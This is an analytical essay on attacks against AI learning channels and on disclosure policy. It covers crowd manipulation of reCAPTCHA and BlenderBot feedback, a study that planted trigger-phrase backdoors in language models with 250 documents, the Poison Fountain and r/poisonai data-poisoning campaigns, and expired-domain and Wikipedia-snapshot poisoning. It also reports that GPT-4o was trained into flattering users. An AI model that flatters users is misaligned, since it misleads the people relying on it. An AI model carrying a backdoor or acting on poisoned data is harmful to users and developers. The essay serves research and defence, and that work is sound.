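The campaign didn't work, and the published figures show why. In 2008 reCAPTCHA was deciphering about 4 million words a day from an average of about 2.6 answers each, or some 10 million answers. Suppose the campaign supplied 1% of them, or 100,000 a day, which would take about 360 hours of typing at 13 seconds a test. The chance that the first three answers to a given word all came from the campaign would be 0.01³, or one in a million. About four words a day would therefore become control words with the obscenity as their answer, in a pool of more than 100,000. After a day, a program that always typed the obscenity would pass about once in 25,000 attempts.

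Doubling the campaign's share would have produced eight times as many false control words, so a much larger crowd could have been a real threat. Von Ahn and colleagues had considered this attack and called it infeasible, reasoning that a program guessing three control words at random would succeed once in 10¹⁵ tries. That calculation doesn't apply to people, who can read the control words. The voting rule and the number of honest visitors protected the system, and would have done so however well the attackers understood them.

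The crowd won the poll for moot anyway. Unlike the Tay trolls, they had drawn up a plan that depended on knowing how the system learned, but they won by patiently voting by hand, on a page they had built to load several tests at once.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and was far more open about it than Microsoft had been about Tay. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) announced that the bot would learn from conversations and feedback, and that Meta would filter or give less weight to suspicious-looking feedback. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any message and choose a reason for a dislike. Meta also published code, models and papers on its methods.

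*BlenderBot 3*, a technical report by Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), describes how Meta would retrain the bot in large batches, without updating it while people were talking to it. This made a large difference, because a troll who spent an evening on BlenderBot could not see the effect the next morning.

The bot still embarrassed Meta within days. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that it was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Despite the resemblance to Tay, the bot can't have learned these things from earlier conversations with its new users, because it had not been retrained since its release. They must have come from its original training data, its web searches, or what people said to it in the same conversation.

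Many users misbehaved, even though Meta required them to promise not to provoke offensive replies on purpose. The Future of Life Institute had expected roughly this kind of warning to fail. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 26% of the conversations were adversarial by that measure.

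The researchers then paid people to judge samples of the bot's messages and compared the judgments with users' votes.

| Bot messages that users had... | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| not voted on | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

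Even in the hostile conversations, people tended to like the better messages and dislike the worse ones, though their likes were less informative than other users'. Most of those who abused the bot were apparently not trying to mislead it, or at least didn't use the buttons to do so. Counting rude users therefore greatly overstates the number of people poisoning the data.

### Finding users who give misleading feedback

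Meta's filter came from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It is based on the idea that a user whose votes are mostly odd is probably a troll, while a single odd vote may be a mistake or a matter of taste.

To find such users, the method splits the feedback into several parts. It trains a model on all but one part, uses it to predict the votes in the part left out, and repeats this until every vote has a prediction. It then counts how often each user's votes differ from the predictions. One version discards all feedback from users whose votes differ too often. Another also discards any remaining votes that conflict with the predictions.

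A softer version scores each vote by combining the probability the model assigned to it with the average probability for the same user's other votes. Suppose the two count equally, the cutoff is 0.5, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two users' votes on a borderline message. The method keeps the first user's vote, which scores 0.7 because that user's other votes average 0.9, and removes the second user's, which scores 0.4 because the others average 0.3.

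Ju and colleagues tested this on a task in which users label messages as safe or unsafe and a program learns to do the same. They used real messages but simulated the trolls, who made up half the users. The table gives the program's error rate for several kinds of troll. The filter is the version that removes both suspicious users and suspicious votes.

| What the trolls did | No filter | Filter | All troll data removed |
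|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, on messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Labelled everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Labelled everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only disguised abuse and labelled it safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

With no trolls, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. Considering only individual votes, and not who cast them, gave worse results in most cases.

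The worrying result is in the last row, where the filter made things worse against trolls who sent only disguised abuse and labelled it as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nobody else was labelling similar messages correctly, so the model had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. They published the failure and called it a realistic threat. An attacker could learn from the paper how to beat the filter, and a researcher could learn which problem to work on next.

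An organised crowd could get past the filter because it assesses users by their record. The simulated users contributed about ten messages each, but if a message board sends a thousand people who each vote once, they have no record to assess. The method also relies on most of the labels being right. In the hardest simulated case about 40% were wrong, and at 50% the unfiltered program did no better than a coin toss. If a crowd outnumbered the honest voters on a narrow subject, the filter could classify the honest voters as trolls.

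The evidence from real BlenderBot conversations is thinner. Ju and colleagues had 527 user messages judged by hand and found that considering a user's other messages made it easier to spot rude or useless ones, but they did not test for dishonest votes. When Xu and colleagues later applied a user-level filter to 94,428 real votes, a model trained to predict which replies were good improved from 80.7% to 82.0% accuracy. Training instead on about 23,000 careful judgments from a small number of known, paid workers gave 88.8%, a much larger improvement.

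### What BlenderBot learned

Xu and colleagues used the votes and the paid judgments to score the bot's past messages, then trained it to produce more like the good ones and fewer like the bad. The resulting version, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original.

The researchers also trained a smaller version of the bot to imitate everything its users had written, which is what many people imagine Tay was doing. Its share of good replies fell from about 83% to 79% by their automatic measure. The users' messages did help when the researchers sifted them as evidence instead of having the bot copy them.

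Hostile users helped Meta improve its defences. After Meta retrained its safety filter on labelled messages from the deployment, the filter's score on such messages rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. Some of that rise is an artefact, because the old filter had been running during the deployment and the remaining unsafe messages were the ones it had missed. Still, this is the kind of repair that supporters of openness hope for, since Meta could hardly have invented all those attacks itself.

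Meta disclosed more about how BlenderBot learned than Microsoft did about Tay, and BlenderBot attracted many thousands of hostile conversations, yet it fared better. That counts against the view that disclosing how a system learns is itself dangerous. But BlenderBot talked to each visitor on a private page, so a troll had no audience unless he posted a screenshot. Meta had also studied what happened to Tay. If it had put BlenderBot on Twitter, retrained it every hour and skipped the filter, the decision to publish its papers might have looked much less wise.

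Slow retraining isn't a complete defence either. Weeks and Cheruvu (2023) study attackers who feed a bot toxic conversations and wait for the operator to train the next version on them. Retraining in batches gives the operator time to check the data, but this helps only if the operator does check it.

### Today's assistants

The big AI companies now disclose roughly what Microsoft disclosed in 2016, in drier language. In 2025 OpenAI said on its help pages that it may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use that conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. Google said in its privacy notice for Gemini that it used chats to improve its models when a user's activity setting was on, and that human reviewers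 read some of them.

These notices exist mainly for privacy reasons. A would-be attacker can learn from them that chats and votes may be used in training, but not how much a vote counts, when the next training run is, or how the company screens out bad-faith input. Researchers who want to know whether the screening works can't learn these details from the notices either.

There is no well-known case of a crowd corrupting ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through their feedback buttons. This is mildly reassuring, since many people would want to do it. The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* suggest that the attack is possible in principle, but companies may filter the votes or use few of them, or trolls may lose interest because the attack takes months to work. Someone may also have done it on a small scale without being noticed. A slight shift in favour of one brand would be harder to notice than Tay's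 offensive tweets, and only the company could trace it to a set of votes.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, is the best-documented failure of feedback at a major company, and it involved no attackers. According to the company's account, the new version had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update on the strength of the good results, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

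A filter like Meta's would not have helped, because it flags people who disagree with everyone else. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 50% of candid ones. No individual voter looks suspicious, and collecting more votes only makes the preference for flattery clearer. Secrecy would not have helped either, because these users weren't trying to teach the model anything. A separate judgment of whether the answers were good might have helped, and this also improved BlenderBot the most.

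### What case reports can show

Microsoft modelled Tay on XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that is much less well known. CNN described XiaoIce as working similarly, with 40 million users and none of the trouble Tay had. XiaoIce is a poor control for Tay because it operated under Chinese censorship and had different users, but it is a reminder that many learning systems never make the news.

Press reports overstate the link between disclosure and attacks, because journalists report a disclosure but not the absence of one. Suppose that the operators of 1,000 chatbots tell users that the systems learn, the operators of another 1,000 don't, and crowds attack five chatbots in each group. The attack rate is the same. But journalists covering the first five will quote the announcement because it is ironic in hindsight, and those covering the other five will have nothing to quote. Anyone who then collects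 the reports will find that half of the attacks followed a disclosure, and will find no mention that the other half followed a decision not to disclose.

A case report is better evidence of how an attack worked than of how often such attacks happen, which no amount of detail about a single case can establish. The /pol/ threads are timestamped, and they show that the crowd gathered before the exploit was found and that the exploit was found by experiment. The reCAPTCHA rules are precise enough to calculate why the flood failed.

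BlenderBot comes closest to giving a rate, because Meta released the ordinary conversations along with the hostile ones. But the 26% comes from one bot whose users had all been told that it would learn from them, and Meta didn't run a second version without telling users this.

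## What happens after a weakness is published

Tay's attackers found their exploit by chance, but researchers often find a weakness first and have to decide whether to publish it. In October 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 planted documents were enough to tamper with language models of very different sizes. Three months later an anonymous group inspired by that study began asking website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. Attackers seldom name the publication that inspired them, so this case shows unusually clearly who responds to a disclosure and what they take from it.

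### The 250-document study

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, much of it copied from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this stage to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, chose a fairly harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a run of random words. A model trained on enough of these documents would learn to write gibberish after the phrase.

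The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models read far more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's training text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

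The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger phrase. They then compared perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, between the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 100 means each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. A rise of 50 was enough for a reader to notice the damage. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work reliably on any of them.

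Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per planted document, the two assumptions give very different numbers.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of it | Share filled by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
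| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Larger models are easier targets if an attack takes only a fixed number of planted documents, because their developers copy text from more places where someone could plant them. They would be safer if an attacker had to plant a fixed share of the training text, since that share grows with the amount of text collected.

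The pattern also held in smaller experiments with other backdoors. In one, the trigger made a partly trained open model switch from English to German. As the share of planted text varied from 0.1% to 5%, success depended almost entirely on how many planted documents the model had trained on. In another, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that Meta's Llama 3.1 would comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked.

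It is not certain why so much clean text fails to dilute the poison, but one likely reason is that nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the planted documents teach. Hillel and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why a hundred dishonest votes had so much effect. If this explanation is right, the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many documents it would take to change a chatbot's answers about a famous person, because millions of honest pages about that person would contradict the planted ones.

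The study has other limits. Its largest model was much smaller than today's leading chatbots. Souly and colleagues did not give the pretrained models the safety training a company would add before release. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also inserted the documents directly, whereas a real attacker has to get pages past a company's crawlers and filters. Anthropic acknowledged in its account that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

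Journalists tended to drop these limits. Hackaday's headline *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) extended the result to models that nobody had tested. Anand was still warning businesses in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (December 2026) that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a model.

### Why the researchers published

Souly and colleagues wrote in an ethics statement that their results might encourage people to attempt poisoning. They published anyway, partly because they thought the results would be of little use to attackers. The gibberish attack had already been published, they had not shown that it would survive a company's full training process, and they released neither code nor data.

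One argument for openness is that attackers have to plant their documents before training, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A warning therefore helps the developer more than the attacker, especially if the developer had assumed that such attacks were impossible on large models.

This argument is reasonable for models that companies have yet to train. It is weaker for a model already in use, because the company doesn't know which phrase to look for and may have to retrain the model if it finds one. Publishing a warning gives developers a reason to look for the 250 documents, but finding them among hundreds of millions is difficult, and Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences that can do it.

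Anthropic added that the main obstacle for attackers had always been getting text into a training set, not uncertainty about how many documents they needed. It said that anyone who could reliably get one page in could make that page longer. The study gives some reason to doubt that example. When the researchers put more planted documents into each batch, the group of texts that a model processes before each adjustment, the attack needed more of them overall. A single very long page might therefore work less well than many small ones, unless the developer cuts it up and scatters the pieces.

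The researchers predicted that disclosure would give attackers little new information, and they accepted the risk that it would draw attention to the weakness. What happened next seems to mostly support their judgment.

### Poison Fountain

The campaign began in early January 2026, when a handful of people in the AI industry, alarmed by what companies were building, asked website owners to add links that would lead AI crawlers to corrupted text. Futurism described this as poisoning the resource that AI companies need most. The Register broke the story, and Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reproduces parts of its report. The person who described the project to The Register worked for a major US technology company and asked for anonymity.

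The campaign has its own Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain. According to a blog post shared on bubbles.town, the campaign aims to serve crawlers a terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026. The data includes code that looks correct at first glance.

The Register described the October study as the inspiration for Poison Fountain, but the campaign uses a different method. In the study, Souly and colleagues planted a few documents that all taught the same response to one rare phrase. Poison Fountain spreads large amounts of faulty material in the hope of making models worse in general. The Register also claimed that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality, but the study's poisoned models wrote normally unless the trigger phrase was present.

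The campaign's organisers want to deliver a terabyte of data every day, roughly 500,000 times the size of the study's 250 documents, which would fit into about 2 megabytes. Either they don't believe that 250 documents are enough for their purpose, or they haven't thought about it. They seem to have taken encouragement from the study but very little technical information.

Even without the study's encouragement, someone might well have started a similar campaign in 2026, since anger at AI companies was growing and opponents of scraping already had tools. Nightshade, a program released in January 2024, alters images so that they mislead image generators trained on them. Nepenthes, released a year later, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The study probably contributed a respectable source, from inside the industry, for the claim that a few people could make a difference.

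### Recruits and jokes

A different Reddit community, r/poisonai, has had more press. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) at one point calls it r/poison. Its members post absurd news stories for AI systems to pick up, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. It also dates from January 2026, but there is no evidence that it grew out of Poison Fountain or the study.

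Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported that the Reddit group had 45,000 followers after its best-known success in June, and AdNews put the figure at 46,000 in August. Both numbers are rounded, but they suggest that the publicity about that success drew few new followers and that most had joined before it. Neither number measures how many people plant false text, because joining the group takes one click and many members are probably there for the jokes.

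The June attempt succeeded against DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to searches. It gave users the false answer that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President Vance bit him. Users of r/poisonai had posted this story with details no attentive reader would believe, such as Vance being 205 years old. A website called WKNA49 then presented it as news. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article alongside an unrelated report from ABC News. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool.

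The evidence points to retrieval rather than data poisoning, although the title of a machine-written summary, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), calls it the latter. The tool cited web pages and gave the false answer within 18 days of the supposed death, too soon for a newly trained model to have learned it. DuckDuckGo also relies on other companies' models. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists several, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out before r/poisonai existed.

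### Has anyone damaged a model?

There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain or r/poisonai has damaged a trained model. AdNews quotes Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, who considers poisoning attacks "pretty effective", but the only success the article describes is the DuckDuckGo answer.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. A model trained on pages from 2026 may not reach the public for many months, and a company that found poison in its data would have little reason to announce it. Outsiders could run a partial test, since anyone can visit Poison Fountain's pages and collect its faulty code. They could ask models to complete similar code and check whether those trained after January 2026 make the same mistakes more often than earlier models do. Comparing these with equally plausible mistakes that the campaign never distributed would help rule out ordinary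 errors.

It is also unclear how the companies that run the crawlers have responded, since none seems to have announced a measure aimed at Poison Fountain. Some developers already filter out known sources of planted text, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network. The campaign's main pages should be easy for AI companies to block, because the organisers have to advertise them to recruit website owners. Copies that participants put on their own sites would be harder to recognise.

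Poisoned data that gets through may do the most harm to universities and small open projects, which have less money for filtering than the companies the campaign opposes. TechRadar warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" in the headline of *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

Reddit told AdNews that it was using AI to detect coordinated fake behaviour and had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. But it took no action against r/poisonai because it considers the group satire. Ford expects AI companies to tolerate some poisoned content because Reddit's ordinary conversation is useful to them.

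### Lapsed addresses and predictable copies

An earlier study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), examined how developers assemble training data and described weaknesses that were more practical to exploit and easier to repair.

Many large image datasets consist of captions and web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the images separately. Some of those addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace the images that the dataset's creators checked, and later developers will download the replacements. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two widely used datasets.

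The other weakness concerned Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its text that developers use for training. Someone who knows roughly when a page will be copied can change it just beforehand. Other editors may undo the change within minutes, but the copy keeps the bad version. An attacker who can predict the timetable can therefore get around Wikipedia's best defence, which is how quickly people and programs repair it.

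According to Souly and colleagues, the earlier study found that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset. That share is more than 1,600 times what 250 documents made up in the largest model's data. Although the figure is an upper estimate and nobody tried the attack on the real Wikipedia, it suggests that getting text into a training set can be easier than Anthropic implies.

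Carlini and colleagues told the datasets' maintainers and Wikipedia before they published the details, and proposed simple fixes. A dataset can include a checksum for each image, which is a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file is altered. Developers then discard any image that doesn't match its checksum. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this fix. The main drawback is that developers also lose harmless images, such as those a website has resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying pages in a less predictable order, or giving editors enough time to correct a page before its copy becomes final.

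Checksums still work when everyone knows about them, so maintainers can announce them freely. The timetable for copying Wikipedia is one of the few details about a learning channel that an operator can usefully hide. Honest users need to know when each copy was made, but they can learn this afterwards. The copying program can also visit pages in a different order each time, much as a cryptographic key can be changed.

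No attack of either kind on a major dataset seems to have become known since, though a careful one might go unnoticed. The 2023 study also didn't inspire anything like Poison Fountain, even though it described a more practical way to plant text. The later study had a small, memorable number and appeared when many more people were angry at AI companies. The attention a disclosure attracts may therefore have little to do with its usefulness to an attacker, which makes that attention hard for researchers to predict from the technical content of their work.

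### The record from software

Software security has much better statistics, because companies monitor millions of computers for known attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to search for files that had exploited a flaw before its public disclosure. Such an attack is called a zero-day attack, because the software's maker has had no days to prepare a fix.

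Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were disclosed, including 11 that nobody had known were used that early. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

Several things inflate the upper figure. Criminals with a secret exploit use it sparingly because each use risks giving it away, so the count before disclosure is tiny. Disclosure removes that reason for restraint, and other criminals start using the exploit too. Security products also get better at recognising an attack once its method is public, so more attacks are counted. And the study covers only flaws that criminals were already exploiting, which are presumably more attractive to them than most.

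Disclosing a flaw can increase attacks far more than it increases harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers use a secret flaw against 10 computers and succeed every time. After disclosure there are 100,000 attacks, but 98% of the targets have installed a patch, so only 2,000 attacks succeed. Attacks have grown 10,000-fold and victims 200-fold. That is still a large increase in victims, and it falls on people who were slow to update. Without disclosure, however, the original attackers might have continued unnoticed for years against carefully chosen targets.

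In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham studied whether the way a flaw is disclosed affects attacks on it. They compared flaws disclosed straight to the public with flaws first reported through limited channels, which gave the software's maker time to respond. They measured attacks using alerts from the intrusion detection systems of a security company's clients.

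Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The effect was stronger in periods when many flaws became public at once and defenders were busy. But the total volume of attacks was about the same under both policies, and attackers mostly just started earlier. Flaws were not assigned to the two policies at random, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. For example, a researcher may be more inclined to go public about a flaw that the maker has ignored.

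Disclosure also appears to speed up repairs. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

A simple example shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a flaw attracts 1,000 attacks in a year, and every attack succeeds until users have a patch, after which none do. In the first month, there are 100 attacks under limited disclosure and 300 under full disclosure. If the patch takes a month either way, full disclosure triples the harm. If publicity gets the patch out in a week, only 70 attacks succeed under full disclosure, compared with 100 under limited disclosure. But if nobody can patch the flaw, all 1,000 attacks succeed under either policy, so giving the operator a head start doesn't help.

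### Why AI systems are a poor match

The last case often applies to a learning channel, because a developer who wants the system to learn from strangers' pages can't use a patch to remove the attackers among those strangers. The developer can filter the text or give less weight to unknown sources, which makes attacks succeed less often but also loses some honest material.

Carlini and colleagues' findings are an exception because they concern how developers copy the data, which developers can change. Telling maintainers first therefore had a clear purpose. There was less reason to do so with Souly and colleagues' result, since no maintainer could have fixed it in 90 days. A private warning could still have given companies time to check their latest data before the press covered the result.

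When a software company releases a patch, millions of users have to install it, and many don't. The operator of a chatbot can change its filters for everyone at once, but new filters don't repair a model already trained on poisoned text.

Fewer attackers may rush to exploit a published weakness when it involves training data rather than software. A criminal with a software exploit knows within seconds whether it worked and can sell or reuse it the same day. Someone who plants text for a future model has to wait months and may never find out whether any company used it. Attackers who target retrieval get feedback much faster, which probably helps explain why the poisoning groups' best-known success is a search answer.

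Attacks of this kind are also harder to count. Security companies recognise an exploit by the traces it leaves, but a false statement planted on a web page looks like any other false statement, and most false statements have no attacker behind them. Researchers could make a count like Bilge and Dumitraş's only for a campaign whose material is public. For Poison Fountain, they could search monthly web archives for its text and see whether it spread after each wave of news coverage.

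## Disclosure rules in force and proposals for better ones

Laws in Europe and California already require some companies to explain certain things about their systems. Most of these laws require a company to disclose that its system learns from the public, which signals it learns from, and roughly how it weights them and when it updates. They don't require it to disclose how it detects manipulation or which weaknesses it knows about. The laws differ more in how they treat a company that wants to withhold information for security reasons.

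### European law

The EU's platform-to-business regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (European Parliament and Council, 2019), requires marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters behind their rankings and explain how much each matters. Sellers and website owners can then improve what they offer. The companies don't have to publish formulas or exact weights.

Companies may also withhold information that would, "with reasonable certainty", let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. The standard is demanding as written, because a company can't meet it just by saying that gaming is possible. But each company decides for itself whether it meets the standard, and it doesn't have to say that it has left something out or give the missing details to a regulator. So a hotel owner who reads a vague description of a booking site's ranking can't tell whether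 the site is protecting travellers or avoiding questions.

The regulation is still in force, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital law, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. National governments preferred to keep some of it. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) would delete many articles but keep the one on ranking, and the Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), adds a review of the remaining articles every three years. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027.

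A separate directive on unfair commercial practices requires sites to give shoppers similar information about rankings. Sites that show consumer reviews must also say whether and how they check that the reviewers are real customers, which makes the directive one of the few laws that cover detection methods. This duty has no security exemption of its own, but a site can comply without helping cheats much, such as by saying that only buyers can review a product. The Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act that would keep its substance, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

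Article 27 of the Digital Services Act covers systems that recommend content, such as social media feeds. Since February 2024, all but small platforms have had to state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have to change them. The article reaches the same levels as the platform-to-business regulation but contains no security exemption. One is hardly necessary, since a social network can probably comply by saying that it mainly recommends posts similar to those a user has liked. A stand-alone chatbot may not count as a platform.

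Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Regulators can require them to explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them, which could cover all five levels. Approved researchers can apply for data to study serious risks to society. A platform can object that this access would create a significant security vulnerability, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. It can also remove sensitive details from its published audit report for security reasons, but it must still send regulators the full version and explain what it removed and why.

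The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those behind the big chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. On the Commission's form, developers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and which web domains supplied the most scraped text. These answers cover the first level and part of the second. Officials deciding how detailed the summary should be must take trade secrets into account, but the Act has no separate exemption for security. An attacker could search the list for domains whose registration has lapsed, the weakness Carlini and colleagues found in image datasets. Developers should therefore check whether a listed domain has changed hands before scraping it again.

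The AI Act also regulates learning in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data for later versions. The provider must also take measures against data poisoning and document its safeguards for regulators, who must keep them confidential. It must warn business customers about known conditions that could make the system less accurate or secure. Regulators could thus learn about all five levels and business customers about part of the fifth, while the public would learn very little.

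None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment to the AI Act that postpones them appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028. Most general chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so the postponement makes little difference to them.

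Users of those chatbots often find out that their conversations may become training data because privacy law requires companies to tell people what they use personal data for. Cornelißen reports that the governments' October position would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". If this becomes law, the notice will be more important, because people can't object to a use they don't know about.

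### California's two laws

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether collection is continuing. A reader can therefore learn whether a system is still taking in new data, and roughly what kind, but not how much weight the developer gives that data. The developer must update the summary when retraining materially changes the system.

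The law exempts some systems entirely, such as those whose only purpose is security or national defence. It doesn't let the developer of an ordinary chatbot leave out a fact because attackers might use it. That seems acceptable for such a general summary, but it would be a poor model for a law that required companies to describe their detectors.

SB 53, which took effect on the same day, mainly covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summarise their risk assessments. The summaries might mention a known weakness if it could contribute to a catastrophe, but developers don't have to explain how a chatbot learns from ratings. They can also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

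A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it is and why it was removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders then know what to ask about, and a court or regulator can still obtain the original later. Adding this procedure to the EU's platform-to-business regulation would fix much of what is wrong with its exemption and place little burden on honest companies.

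### Should only auditors see the details?

De Laat would give oversight bodies everything and the general public much less. He worries about gaming, but also that published training data would expose private information and that companies would fight to keep their models from rivals. Showing the material only to officials bound to secrecy addresses all three concerns. He admits that many models are so complex that even officials would learn little from reading them, so he would prefer companies to use models that people can understand, even if these are less accurate.

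He would still let people obtain a full explanation of any decision that affects them. He accepts that each explanation gives away a few clues, but a determined cheat could collect many of them. Suppose a lender's score is a starting value plus five weighted facts about the applicant. A swindler with six suitably different accounts could calculate the starting value and all five weights if each explanation included the exact score, and the swindler in Kenya had 30 SIM cards. An explanation that gives only the main reasons for a refusal, such as two missed payments, reveals much less, and an honest applicant can still check whether the payments were missed.

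Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command, makes a similar proposal in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, published in The Regulatory Review. He distinguishes "audit transparency", which means showing regulators a system's design, training data and results, from "operational transparency", which means showing the decision criteria to the people subject to its decisions. He considers operational transparency risky when people have strong reasons to game the system, have the technical skill to work out how inputs affect decisions, and can exploit a gap between what the system measures and what it is meant to achieve.

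The condition about technical ability is the weakest part of this test. Publishing the rule gives less to people who can work it out themselves than to people who can't. Talbert may mean that only skilled people can use a published rule, which is plausible for a complicated model, but anyone can follow a simple rule once somebody has posted it. It would be better to ask how much the disclosure adds to what attackers can already find out.

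Talbert's main examples are search ranking and credit scoring, and he says an industry now helps people raise their credit scores without becoming better borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg use credit scoring to make almost the opposite point, since someone who starts paying debts on time has become a better borrower. Both are right about different parts of the score. Some Americans pay to be added to a stranger's old credit card account so that its good history appears on their record, but that history doesn't help a lender predict whether they will repay. A lender could safely tell people that late payments count against them and stop counting history from strangers' accounts.

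Audit access also creates another copy of the secret, or at least more people who know it. Talbert recommends the approach of the US Census Bureau, which lets approved researchers study confidential data in secure facilities. This works well for large datasets, which nobody can memorise, but less well for short rules. An auditor who learns that a detector ignores accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers will still know that after leaving the facility. Operators should therefore protect large secrets with controlled access and be able to change short ones quickly.

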